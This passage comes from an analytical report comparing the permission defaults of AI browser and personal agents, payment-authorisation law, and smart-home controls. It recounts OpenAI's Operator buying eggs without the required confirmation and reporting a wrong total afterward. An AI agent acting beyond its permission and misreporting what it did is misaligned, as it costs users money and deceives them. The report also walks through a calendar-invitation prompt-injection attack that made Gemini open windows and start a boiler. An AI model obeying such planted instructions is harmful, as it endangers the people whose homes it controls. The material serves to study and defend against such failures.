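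Google words its other promises just as carefully. *Android's Agentic Future* says Gemini is designed to require confirmation before purchases. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) promises confirmation only for "some sensitive tasks". OpenAI also writes that ChatGPT is "designed to" ask. A company might write "designed to" out of caution even when permissions are enforced, but the phrase would equally fit a model that usually asks but sometimes doesn't, so a user can't tell which they have.

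### Five actions compared

The table shows what each agent does if the user changes nothing. For Claude, that means automatic mode in the newer side panel.

| Action | ChatGPT (August to November 2026) | Claude in Chrome (November 2026) | Gemini (August to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Asks before a payment in its browsers; through an app, it may ask or refuse | Barred in every mode | Spark is designed to ask; auto browse may hand the final payment to the user. Google warns of purchases without permission |
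| Sending a message | Counts as higher risk in apps, so ChatGPT may ask or refuse; the desktop browser asks. Unclear: whether the cloud browser always asks | No compulsory prompt; the safety check decides | Designed to ask |
| Posting publicly | Unclear: OpenAI's list of higher-risk actions names comments but not posts | Unclear: on neither list, so presumably the safety check decides | Unclear: a post may count as a communication or a web form |
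| Deleting | Counts as higher risk in apps; the desktop browser asks | Asks before permanent deletion in every mode. Unclear: moving something to the bin | Designed to ask before changing data, except for bulk changes in Google Tasks |
| Reading private data | Asks before visiting a new website. Unclear: which private data in apps counts as low risk | Asks before opening financial sites; reads whatever is visible in the tabs it uses | Reads connected apps; auto browse aims to ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |

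The defaults protect users most clearly when an agent buys something and least clearly when it posts, although Yan's participants resisted posting more than any other action. A vendor could clear this up by adding "posting" to its list of actions that need the user's approval.

Agents have the most freedom to act without asking when they are reading, which is useful for tasks like finding a flight number in an old email. But an agent can later disclose private data through an action that looks harmless, such as filling in a form. Google warns that Gemini may share names, contact details and files with the websites it uses.

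### Changes since July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company trained the agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. The user had to watch while the agent did some tasks, including sending emails. OpenAI expected to keep adjusting how much oversight the agent needed. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had replaced the agent with ChatGPT Work, according to its page *ChatGPT agent*.

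The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work started with tighter limits than its predecessor. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could use only public pages. It couldn't sign in or pay, and the task stopped if a website required either. Around late August, Notebookcheck reported that the browser could handle sites that need a login. By October it could also stay signed in for later tasks, and OpenAI listed payments among the actions the browser would ask about.

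That is a clear loosening since July 2026. The change since July 2025 is smaller, because ChatGPT agent could already use sites where the user had logged in and buy things with permission. Supervision has changed more. The first agent needed someone to watch it send an email, but according to the October guide, a task can keep running after the user has turned off their phone and pauses only when it needs an answer.

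OpenAI now also lets some ChatGPT plugins carry out asset trades for adults with US accounts, according to *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, updated around 22 November 2026. The user must confirm each trade separately in a process that the financial provider controls, and a saved app permission doesn't count as confirmation. OpenAI therefore permits some transactions with large potential losses, but this doesn't show that it has dropped its earlier refusal to make bank transfers.

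Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* of 2 August 2026 named no default mode and barred permanent deletion in every mode. By 30 August, Anthropic had made automatic mode the default in the newer panel but kept the ban on permanent deletion. By 12 November, Claude could delete things permanently with explicit permission. All three versions banned purchases.

Google made no comparable change to its promises between July and October 2026. In both months, it described Spark as designed to ask before spending money or sending emails. Three months is a short record, though, and Google made auto browse available to more people during that time.

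Where the companies loosened their defaults, they mostly replaced a ban with an approval prompt. A user can now have the agent empty a bin full of old newsletters, but protection against unwanted deletions depends on the user, and many of Yan's participants approved a permanent deletion that nobody had requested. People might look harder at a deletion prompt in automatic mode, where prompts are rarer, but none of the companies has published a test of that.

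Buying hasn't loosened in the same way. OpenAI's new payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, requires a face or fingerprint check for every Wallet purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). But dots can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, as Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out, so the check doesn't cover every purchase a dot makes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card* reported that OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases within a spending limit, a category or a period of time, instead of approving each payment.

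### Why the starting setting matters

People often keep a default even when changing it is easy and the stakes are high. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. They could opt out, whereas earlier recruits had to opt in. Participation was 86% among the new employees and 49% among those hired in the year before the change. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had chosen.

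Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect. The effect varied widely between studies. It was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

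Both conditions could apply to agents. Anthropic tells users that it tested automatic mode extensively before releasing it, and many will reasonably take the default as the company's advice. OpenAI labels the option to allow every website "not recommended", which should discourage users from choosing it.

Studies of phones are closer to the case of agents because they also concern access to private data. At the time of *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could only accept them all or not install it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) gave a small group of Android users a permission manager, which let them control single permissions. After a week, the participants also began to receive reminders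 of how often apps were using their data. In response, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. The 58% had evidently kept settings that they no longer wanted once they knew what the apps were doing.

None of this gives a figure for personal agents, but people will probably abandon a cautious default more readily than a permissive one. When an agent asks before acting, each prompt reminds the user of the setting, and some prompts include a button to turn future ones off. A person whose agent acts without asking may have no reason to think about the setting until something goes wrong. People who start with an agent that asks can loosen the setting after some experience, but a vendor that starts them with one that acts may not learn that they objected until the agent has already sent a message.

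OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't state in their guides how many people change these settings. The closest evidence is the share of Claude Code sessions that newer users ran without approval prompts, which shows that some people will change a default that interrupts them. But programmers are more used to changing settings than most people, and a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions. There is no similar figure for users who switch an agent from acting on its own to asking first.

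### What the vendors gain and lose

Fewer prompts make an agent more convenient. Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, published when ChatGPT agent appeared, describes its requests for permission as a welcome safety measure but says they meant users couldn't leave the agent unsupervised on an important task. Its predecessor, Operator, had annoyed users by asking for help with things it should have managed alone. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user on OpenAI's forum described having to approve the same harmless updates to a project list every time and asked for a way to allow them in advance. One post can't show how common the complaint is, but many people who have used such an agent for a week will probably recognise it.

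Competition adds to that pressure. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, cites an estimate that Meta's personal agent, Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Several other companies sell similar agents. A company whose agent asks more often than its rivals' may lose customers before they see the benefit of its caution, because people notice every prompt but rarely the mistake it prevented.

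A vendor may also earn money when its agent completes a sale. In September 2025, The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* reported that shops would pay OpenAI a small fee on purchases made in ChatGPT. The user still had to confirm each order. OpenAI wasn't taking a cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet when it launched in November 2026, though Engadget expects that to change. A fee gives the vendor a reason to make approval quick, and perhaps eventually optional, but that doesn't prove fees determined any current default. Anthropic, which has the strictest rule on buying, may simply think its browser agent isn't ready.

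The risk of errors, however, gives vendors a reason to ask more often. A wrong purchase can lead to a refund, a bad headline or a lawsuit, and any of these may cost a vendor more than it earned from the sale. A prompt reduces that risk even if the user barely reads it, because the vendor can show afterwards that the user agreed. The security check in ChatGPT Wallet reportedly creates a clear record of each purchase that could help in a dispute. Such a record can help either the customer or the vendor prove whether the customer approved a charge. Vendors trying to avoid blame may therefore add more prompts without making sure that people can judge them well.

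The vendors also try to place responsibility directly on the user. Google tells people who use auto browse that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* is softer, saying that some network features carry risks the industry hasn't fully solved and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. That is a fair argument for letting people who understand the risk choose, but a weaker one for a default, which applies to people who never made the choice.

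A court might not accept these statements, but they affect vendors' incentives in the meantime. If the customer pays for a mistaken purchase, the vendor still benefits from a smoother product and suffers only damage to its reputation. Anthropic's version makes the user responsible for messages, published content and data that Claude changes. It also covers purchases, which Anthropic's own rules forbid Claude to make.

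## Purchases and payments

In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He wanted a price, but Operator bought the eggs for $31.43.

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Fowler recounts that he had logged Operator in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, but hadn't thought about the credit cards saved there. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, and he told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The charge covered $13.19 for the eggs, plus delivery, service and bag fees, a priority charge and a $3 tip.

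OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, but it placed this order without asking. It reported the order afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

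Operator had therefore gone from asking before it acted to acting first and notifying Fowler afterward, and the price it gave him was wrong by almost $12. He learned the real price from a notice sent by his card company, which was independent of the agent.

The safeguard seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was about to buy something. Once Fowler had logged in, no other check prevented Operator from using his card. When OpenAI released Operator, Willison had advised people to let it reach the checkout, give it their payment details only then, and clear the session straight afterwards. That would have saved Fowler $31, but it requires the user to be at the computer for every purchase.

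### How a payment can carry permission

Instacart couldn't tell that Fowler had asked only for a search, because the order came from his account and used his card. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let shops and payment companies check what a user has allowed. It requires the user's agent to present signed records of that permission, called mandates.

The article *Agents of Commerce* describes the three mandates in the protocol's first version. The intent mandate recorded what the user wanted, such as a particular pair of running shoes below a certain price. The cart mandate recorded what was in the basket, and the payment mandate recorded the user's authorisation to pay.

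Version 0.2, which Google released in spring 2026, covers the same ground with two mandates, each of which can be open or closed. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, they work like this:

- Open mandates set out what the user wants, as limits that a later purchase has to meet.
- A closed Checkout Mandate approves one exact basket.
- A closed Payment Mandate approves the payment for that basket and no other.

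If the user is present, she approves the finished basket. Suppose an agent has filled one with eggs:

1. The shop sends the agent a signed copy of the basket, with the items and the price.
2. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without any language model. The user sees the basket and the payment there, and signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a wallet provider. That company checks the mandate and releases a payment credential.
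4. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, and the payment goes through.
5. The shop and the payment company return signed receipts.

Each mandate contains a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents of the basket. If someone adds a $3 tip after the user has signed, the code no longer matches the basket and the shop should refuse the order.

If the user will be absent, she signs open mandates beforehand. These contain her limits and a key that identifies her agent, and the specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with hers. The shop then checks the basket against each limit, and the payment side checks the payment in the same way. Google's example is buying tickets from a limited run the moment they go on sale.

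An open mandate is a standing rule that parties outside the model enforce. The specification requires conventional code to check it, even where a shop uses a language model for everything else. If a mandate had set a limit of $10 for a dozen eggs including delivery, Instacart's system would have rejected Fowler's order regardless of how Operator interpreted his request.

None of this helps if the agent can use a saved card in an ordinary online checkout, as Operator could. An owner who sets up mandates also has to keep the agent away from her other ways of paying.

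### What a signed mandate doesn't settle

The agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of the task, and the specification leaves open how it should do so. If the user asks for a refundable flight and the agent omits the word "refundable", every later check can succeed and she still gets a ticket she can't return. The protocol guards against purchases that differ from the mandate she signed, so her only chance to prevent this is to notice the missing condition on the trusted screen before she signs.

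The parties may also be less separate than they appear. AP2 defines five roles, including the shopping agent, the trusted surface and the holder of the card details, but it lets one company fill several or all of them. A shop may accept a signature because it comes from an agent provider on a trusted list, without a credential belonging to the user. In that case, the evidence in a dispute about whether the user agreed would come from the company whose agent made the purchase.

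The mandates and receipts together show what the user and each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how to use them to resolve a dispute or who bears the loss.

### Which products use it

Google announced in *Put Gemini to work for you*, published on 17 November 2026, that Gemini now makes purchases through AP2, using Visa and Mastercard tokens in place of the card number, with American Express to follow. Users can set a "hard spending cap", and Google says Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget". The announcement doesn't make clear whether the cap is an enforced permission, as it would be inside a signed mandate.

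In the announcement, Google also loosened what it promised in October, when it wrote in its guide that Spark was designed to ask before a purchase. Gemini is now designed to get "confirmation or pre-approval" before it clicks "Buy". Users can set routine steps they already trust, such as adding cereal to a grocery basket, to "Always allow". In Google's grocery example, though, Gemini filled the basket and then sent the user to Instacart to complete the order.

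It isn't clear how many people can pay this way. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Google made Gemini's task mode free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India, but named no countries for payments. The Google Wallet page for tracking these purchases is restricted to adults in the United States, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*. For each open task, it lists the item, the budget, whether the user has confirmed, the expiry date and the permitted shops. To change a task, the user has to cancel it in Gemini and start again. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* that the page hasn't reached the Android app, so Android phone owners have to open it in a browser.

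Mastercard has a compatible system called Verifiable Intent, which records what a consumer has authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent used it to buy a cup of coffee on instructions the customer had given in advance. A single purchase shows that the parts work together, but not whether people set sensible limits or what happens when they complain.

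Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 April. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another on how users delegate to agents. The companies that sell agents and process cards are therefore writing the rules for what counts as a user's permission.

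### EU law asks first, with exceptions

EU regulators set a default permission for online payments long before anyone sold a shopping agent. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to apply strong customer authentication when a customer pays online. The customer must prove who she is with at least two independent elements: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint.

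The authentication also has to be linked to the payment. The customer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. If a shop raises the price from €25 to €40 afterwards, the approval is void. This is in effect ask-then-act enforced by the bank, and it resembles a closed Payment Mandate, except that the bank's screen doesn't have to show what is in the basket.

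The technical standards that followed in 2018 let payment companies skip the authentication in several cases:

- Small payments: up to €30 each online, until they add up to €100 or there have been five in a row since the last authentication.
- Recurring payments: a series with the same amount and the same payee, once the customer has authenticated the first.
- Trusted payees: shops that the customer has put on a list at her bank, which itself requires authentication.
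- Low-risk payments: up to €500, depending on the payment company's fraud rate.

These exemptions let a bank skip the prompt but don't require it to, so a careful bank may still prompt a customer who buys a €6 sandwich.

Payments that the shop starts follow separate rules. A customer can give a shop a mandate to charge her card later, as a hotel does for the minibar. Under the April compromise text of the planned Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), she has to authenticate when she sets up the mandate but not for later charges, provided that those happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

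That condition is hard to apply to agents. A weekly charge for whatever the shop decides to send would meet it. But if the customer's own agent chooses and orders her groceries every Friday, she is arguably involved through the agent, and the payment would need authentication or one of the exemptions. The recitals on authentication don't mention agents, so the question is open. The April text would also allow recurring bank transfers of varying amounts without fresh authentication, if the customer has agreed the frequency and amounts with the payee and authenticated the arrangement at her bank.

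The regulation isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029, and PSD2 governs payments until then. According to the April text, authentication requirements should not change substantially, so an agent's owner will probably see bank prompts in the same situations as now.

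Payment companies will have to offer their customers spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*. This addition could matter more because a limit at the bank would apply to any vendor's agent, including one that had found a saved card.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase in the EU

Whether a customer approved a payment often determines who is liable for it. Under EU law, if she didn't authorise the payment, her bank generally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

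If she did authorise it, payment law mostly leaves her dependent on the shop's refund policy, even if she misread the screen. But if the shop started the payment, she has eight weeks to reclaim it from her bank when her authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected.

An agent's mistake fits neither category neatly. A customer who tells her agent to spend up to €30 a week on groceries has authorised something, so she probably bears the loss if it buys the wrong kind of milk. A €200 order on the same instruction is further from what she agreed to. The bank may argue that she was grossly negligent in giving the agent her card details. PSD2 doesn't settle that argument, because it has no category for a customer's own software that exceeds its instructions. Under PSD2, however, a record that someone used the card correctly isn't enough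 by itself to show that she consented.

The planned regulation adds a right to a refund when a fraudster poses as the customer's bank. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as protection for consumers "manipulated into making payments" and says the bank must prove any fraud or gross negligence by the customer. An attacker could also send a fake bank email to an agent that reads its owner's inbox. It is also unclear whether the owner could claim a refund if the attacker manipulated only the agent.

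### The United States and the United Kingdom

US law has no equivalent of the EU's default. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, deals mainly with errors and losses and doesn't require customers to authenticate each online purchase. It does require advance authorisation, in writing or its electronic equivalent, for debits that recur at regular intervals.

A transfer counts as unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Her loss is at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning that it is missing, and at most $500 if she reports it later. Her loss can exceed $500 if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

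But the definition excludes anyone to whom the customer gave her card or login, until she tells her bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable if a relative or colleague goes beyond what she allowed. If the same reasoning applies to an agent, the bank owes her nothing for a purchase she never wanted.

Regulation E's rule on handing over the means of payment to another "person" may not apply to an agent, because a person there means a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer gave her login to the agent's vendor, which is an organisation, while she could argue that she used a tool that malfunctioned. Logging an agent in to a grocery site that hides the card number also may not count as handing over the means of payment.

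Fowler paid by credit card, so Regulation Z applied. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Fowler had logged Operator in himself, and he received the eggs. Complaining to OpenAI, whose safeguard had failed, would have been easier than disputing the charge with his card company.

The United Kingdom took its rules from the same EU directive, through the Payment Services Regulations 2017, so authentication and refunds work much as they do in the EU. Customers can be liable for up to £35 of the loss from a lost or stolen card. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) writes the detailed authentication rules and can now change them without waiting for the EU. Its Consumer Duty also requires banks and payment firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. An FCA-regulated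 bank that let agents empty accounts could be in breach of this duty, but the duty is too broad to determine who pays for a single mistaken order.

### A grocery order and a flight

Suppose a woman told her agent to order groceries every Friday for up to €30, and this week's order comes to €25. She also asked it to find her a flight to Lisbon, and it chose one for €900. The table shows how the rules apply to each purchase, or to the same amount in local currency, assuming she pays by debit card.

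| | €25 grocery order | €900 flight |
|---|---|---|
| EU: must she approve it? | Usually not, though her bank may insist. It has to authenticate her again after about five such orders, or sooner if she makes other small payments | Yes, unless the airline is on her list of trusted payees |
| EU: who bears the loss? | She does if the order was within her instruction. **Open:** whether a purchase outside it is unauthorised, in which case the bank refunds her | She does if she approved it, subject to the fare's refund terms. **Open:** what happens if the agent completed the authentication itself |
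| US: must she approve it? | Not each order. She must authorise the series in advance if the shop debits her account at regular intervals | No |
| US: who bears the loss? | Probably she does, because she gave the agent access and received the food | Probably she does. **Open:** for both purchases, whether an agent or its vendor is a "person" to whom she gave access |
| UK: must she approve it? | Usually not, as in the EU | Yes, with the same exception |
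| UK: who bears the loss? | As in the EU, with the same open point | As in the EU, with the same open point |

The exemption for recurring payments doesn't cover the groceries, because the total changes every week. To avoid prompts altogether, she can add the supermarket to her bank's trusted list, if the bank offers one. That broad permission would also let the agent, or anyone who had taken control of it, buy €400 of champagne there.

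The legally required prompt would not reveal a wrong date on the flight. Her bank shows her only €900 and the airline's name. If the agent has booked 14 May instead of 14 June, both are right, and she approves. Her approval also makes her the person who authorised the payment, which leaves her worse off than if the bank had never asked and the law treated the purchase as unauthorised. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases is little help here because it excludes flights and food that spoils quickly.

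An agent with access to a user's text messages could read a one-time code and enter it. The bank's records would then show a properly authenticated payment that she had never seen. A fingerprint is harder for an agent to supply, so she has good reason to choose that method before giving an agent access to her messages.

### Approving each payment or setting a limit

Requiring approval for every payment stops some fraud. In The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a payments consultant says that card payments with strong authentication have about half the fraud rate of those without it. The two groups of payments differ in other ways, so authentication may not explain the whole gap.

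The same article shows that requiring a person's approval may not stop fraud if that person has been deceived. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in Europe in 2024, largely because scammers had persuaded them to make the payments themselves. The banks had correctly verified their customers' identities, but that didn't reveal the deception. An agent's owner is in a similar position when a fake shop has deceived her agent and the approval prompt shows a plausible name and price.

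Spending limits don't depend on her attention at the moment of payment. But a limit of €30 per order permits ten orders in a day, so she also needs a weekly or monthly total. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first purchase was rejected, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, even though the mandates are supposed to constrain that agent. Her bank or wallet provider sees all the payments and is better placed to enforce a total.

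A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong groceries, so users also need a way to get refunds. Google lets users set the budget, but according to TecnoAndroid, Google Wallet doesn't handle refunds and refers users to the seller or their bank. The seller may reasonably point out that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A vendor that wanted people to trust its agent with small purchases could promise to cover the agent's mistakes up to the limit, which would also give the vendor a financial reason to improve the agent.

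Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of prompts and notices, that the agent is wrong one time in twenty, that she stops 60% of wrong purchases at a prompt, and that a prompt costs €0.50 of her time. If the supermarket refunds half of what she complains about, a prompt for the €25 order prevents about €0.38 of loss on average, less than the €0.50 it costs. A limit with a notice is the better choice, and it spares her a prompt every Friday that she would soon stop reading.

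For a nonrefundable €900 flight, a prompt prevents €27 of loss on average. The prompt would be worth the interruption even if she noticed only one wrong booking in 50. If she could recover 90% of the fare by cancelling promptly, the prompt would still prevent €2.70 of loss, so the flight should need her approval in either case. US rules come close to guaranteeing such a refund for many flights. For bookings made at least a week before departure, airlines must offer either free cancellation within 24 hours or a 24-hour hold.

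These figures are invented, and 60% may be too high for small extras, since most people with user-set rules in Yan's experiment approved the lounge pass when asked. A low spending limit on anything outside the task would have blocked that purchase without relying on users to refuse it.

A bank prompt showing the amount and the airline isn't enough for the user to approve the flight. She also needs to see the date, the name on the ticket and the cancellation deadline, on a screen that takes them from the airline's booking rather than the agent's summary. The summary can be wrong, as it was when Operator listed the eggs at $19.68.

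## Smart homes, household robots and insulin pumps

Software that controls a window, a heater or a drug pump can injure someone, whereas a mistaken purchase usually costs only money. In 2025, security researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini open the windows of a flat, and a request for approval would probably have stopped the attack. But a delay can also injure someone. An insulin pump that asked for approval before every adjustment would endanger its user whenever they slept.

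### A calendar invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web app, its phone app and Google Assistant. All of them used prompt injection, with instructions planted in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The attacker needed to know little more than the victim's email address.

The attacks on household devices had three steps:

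1. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, and Gemini reads the title along with the rest of the calendar.
3. The victim makes an ordinary reply, and Gemini operates a device through Google Home, the company's smart-home system.

The researchers opened windows, started a boiler and switched on lights this way, using only their own accounts and homes. In other scenarios, Gemini leaked emails, deleted calendar events or started a Zoom call that showed the user on video. In the window attack, the user had written to Gemini just before it opened the window, but about something else. A system that accepts any recent reply as permission would have allowed the attack.

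Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by its impact and its likelihood. They based impact on the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. They based likelihood on the average of six factors, such as the skill and equipment the attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. They rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, were therefore high or above, although the paper's summary gives 73%.

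Opening the windows was one of the four critical scenarios, while the boiler and the lights were rated high. The researchers rated the open window critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and they also noted that a burglar could climb in. They considered it only a minor disruption to the user's day, because closing it takes no special effort. Closing the window reverses the agent's action but does not undo a photograph or a burglary. A notice helps only if the user reads it before anyone takes advantage, and the researchers point out that someone who is away may not discover a running boiler for days.

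The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In its response, printed in the paper, Google describes three main changes. It began requiring explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including device control, improved its detection of suspicious links, and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google also reran the original attacks with many variations and was satisfied that the defences worked.

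Nassi and colleagues estimate that good defences would lower the risk to medium for the window and to low for the boiler. They assumed a set of defences that only partly matches Google's, then judged how much more skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, without retesting Gemini. They left out one defence, a countdown with a cancel button, because it relies on the user to stop the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort.

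An approval prompt should work better against this attack than it did in Yan's experiment, where people approved many actions that looked helpful. A user who has just asked about meetings needs no further information to refuse a request to open the window, because it makes no sense in that context. But an attacker could choose a more plausible action, such as turning up the heating in January.

### What home assistants ask before they act

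Google treats locks and heaters very differently. Google's *Secondary user verification*, a guide for companies that connect their devices to Google Assistant, describes two kinds of check. One is a yes-or-no question, and the other is a PIN. Google requires a PIN before the assistant does any of the following:

- unlocks a door
- opens a door, garage, gate or window
- disarms an alarm
- turns a camera on or off
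- restarts a router, updates its software or changes its network controls.

The device company's software checks the PIN, so this is an enforced permission. An attacker can use an invitation to tell an assistant to open the window, but can't supply a PIN they don't know. Heaters aren't on the list. For temperature changes, the guide requires a yes-or-no question only for air conditioners in Japan.

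Gemini has a stricter limit than the older Assistant. As of April 2026, according to Google's help page on smart-home control, the Gemini phone app couldn't unlock doors or complete any security action that needed a PIN. Instead, it opened the Google Home app, where the user finished the action, so Gemini is an advise-only agent for locks.

Turning on a heater or raising a thermostat is an ordinary command, like switching on a lamp. Google warns that its home controls are "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes", and tells people not to rely on Gemini for devices that could hurt someone by failing to start or stop. An electric heater is such a device, yet Google lists heaters among those Gemini can operate.

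Someone who connects Google Home to Gemini lets Gemini control every device in the account, including any they add later, so permission given for lamps this year will also cover a heater next year. Gemini can also switch power outlets on and off by name, and the command is the same whether the owner has plugged in a lamp or an iron.

The ban on unlocking has side effects. Nuki, a lock maker, tells customers that they can no longer lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement, though the same page still lists the spoken command for locking. If Nuki is right, a rule meant to keep doors shut also stops people from locking them by voice. People who find a limit too strict may also switch to a tool with a looser one. When ElPell asked on Google's forum, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, why Gemini wouldn't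 open a garage door from a watch, a Google specialist suggested, among other options, going back to the older Assistant, which still allowed it.

Amazon lets its assistant, Alexa, unlock doors under several conditions. When Amazon introduced the feature, Consumer Reports found that it was off by default. The owner had to re-enter their account password to turn it on, then say a PIN each time they unlocked a door. Alexa disabled the feature after three wrong PINs. An obvious weakness of a spoken PIN is that everyone in the room can hear it. The lock maker Schlage was still advertising voice unlocking with Alexa in July 2023 (Schlage, 2023).

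Without a PIN to show that the speaker knows the code, an assistant may have little evidence of whose permission it has. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that anyone who speaks to Alexa can operate the connected devices, and advises people to check afterwards that the device did what they asked. A visiting child can therefore turn on a heater, and the owner can't assume from Alexa's "OK" that the heater has turned on or off.

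Home assistants also act on rules that their owners set long before. Google (2026) announced in May that owners could use camera footage to trigger automations. The owner describes an event in ordinary language, such as a delivery, a car door left open or a raccoon near the bins, and the automation runs when Gemini detects it. Unlike a spending limit, this kind of rule depends on a model's interpretation of an image. Mistaking a shadow for a person does no harm if the rule turns on a porch light, but it matters more if the rule turns on a heater in an empty house.

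### A household robot with hands

A robot can get around some of these limits because it doesn't need a connection to the device. According to The Robot Report, the robotics company 1X promises that NEO, its $20,000 humanoid, will open doors for guests from the first day. A robot that is already indoors can turn the handle without sending the lock a command, so requiring a PIN for commands wouldn't stop it.

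It isn't clear how many people own NEO, 1X's household robot. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reported that 1X planned to deliver it by December, while Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, says the first deployments to consumers have begun. According to OODA Loop, 1X also hadn't specified which chores NEO would do without human help at launch.

1X's website says NEO "works autonomously by default" (quoted in The NESS, 2025). If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Operators wear virtual-reality headsets and work from a list of tasks that the owner can edit, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says nobody operates NEO remotely unless the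 owner requests it.

The owner can therefore control several things in advance:

- when a remote operator may work, and on which chores
- which rooms are "no-go" zones for the robot
- whether the robot blurs the people it sees
- whether 1X may use data from the home to improve NEO.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that it doesn't sell owners' data or build a profile of them, and that they can opt out of helping to improve the robot. That default is permissive, because owners help unless they opt out.

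These settings resemble approving a plan and setting a time limit. An owner who schedules an hour of laundry has approved the operator's presence and the task, but not each drawer the operator opens to put the clothes away. A human operator can recognise a private letter and look away, which may be better than what software would do, but the owner still has to trust a stranger. Guests haven't agreed to any of this, and face blurring protects them only if the owner turns it on.

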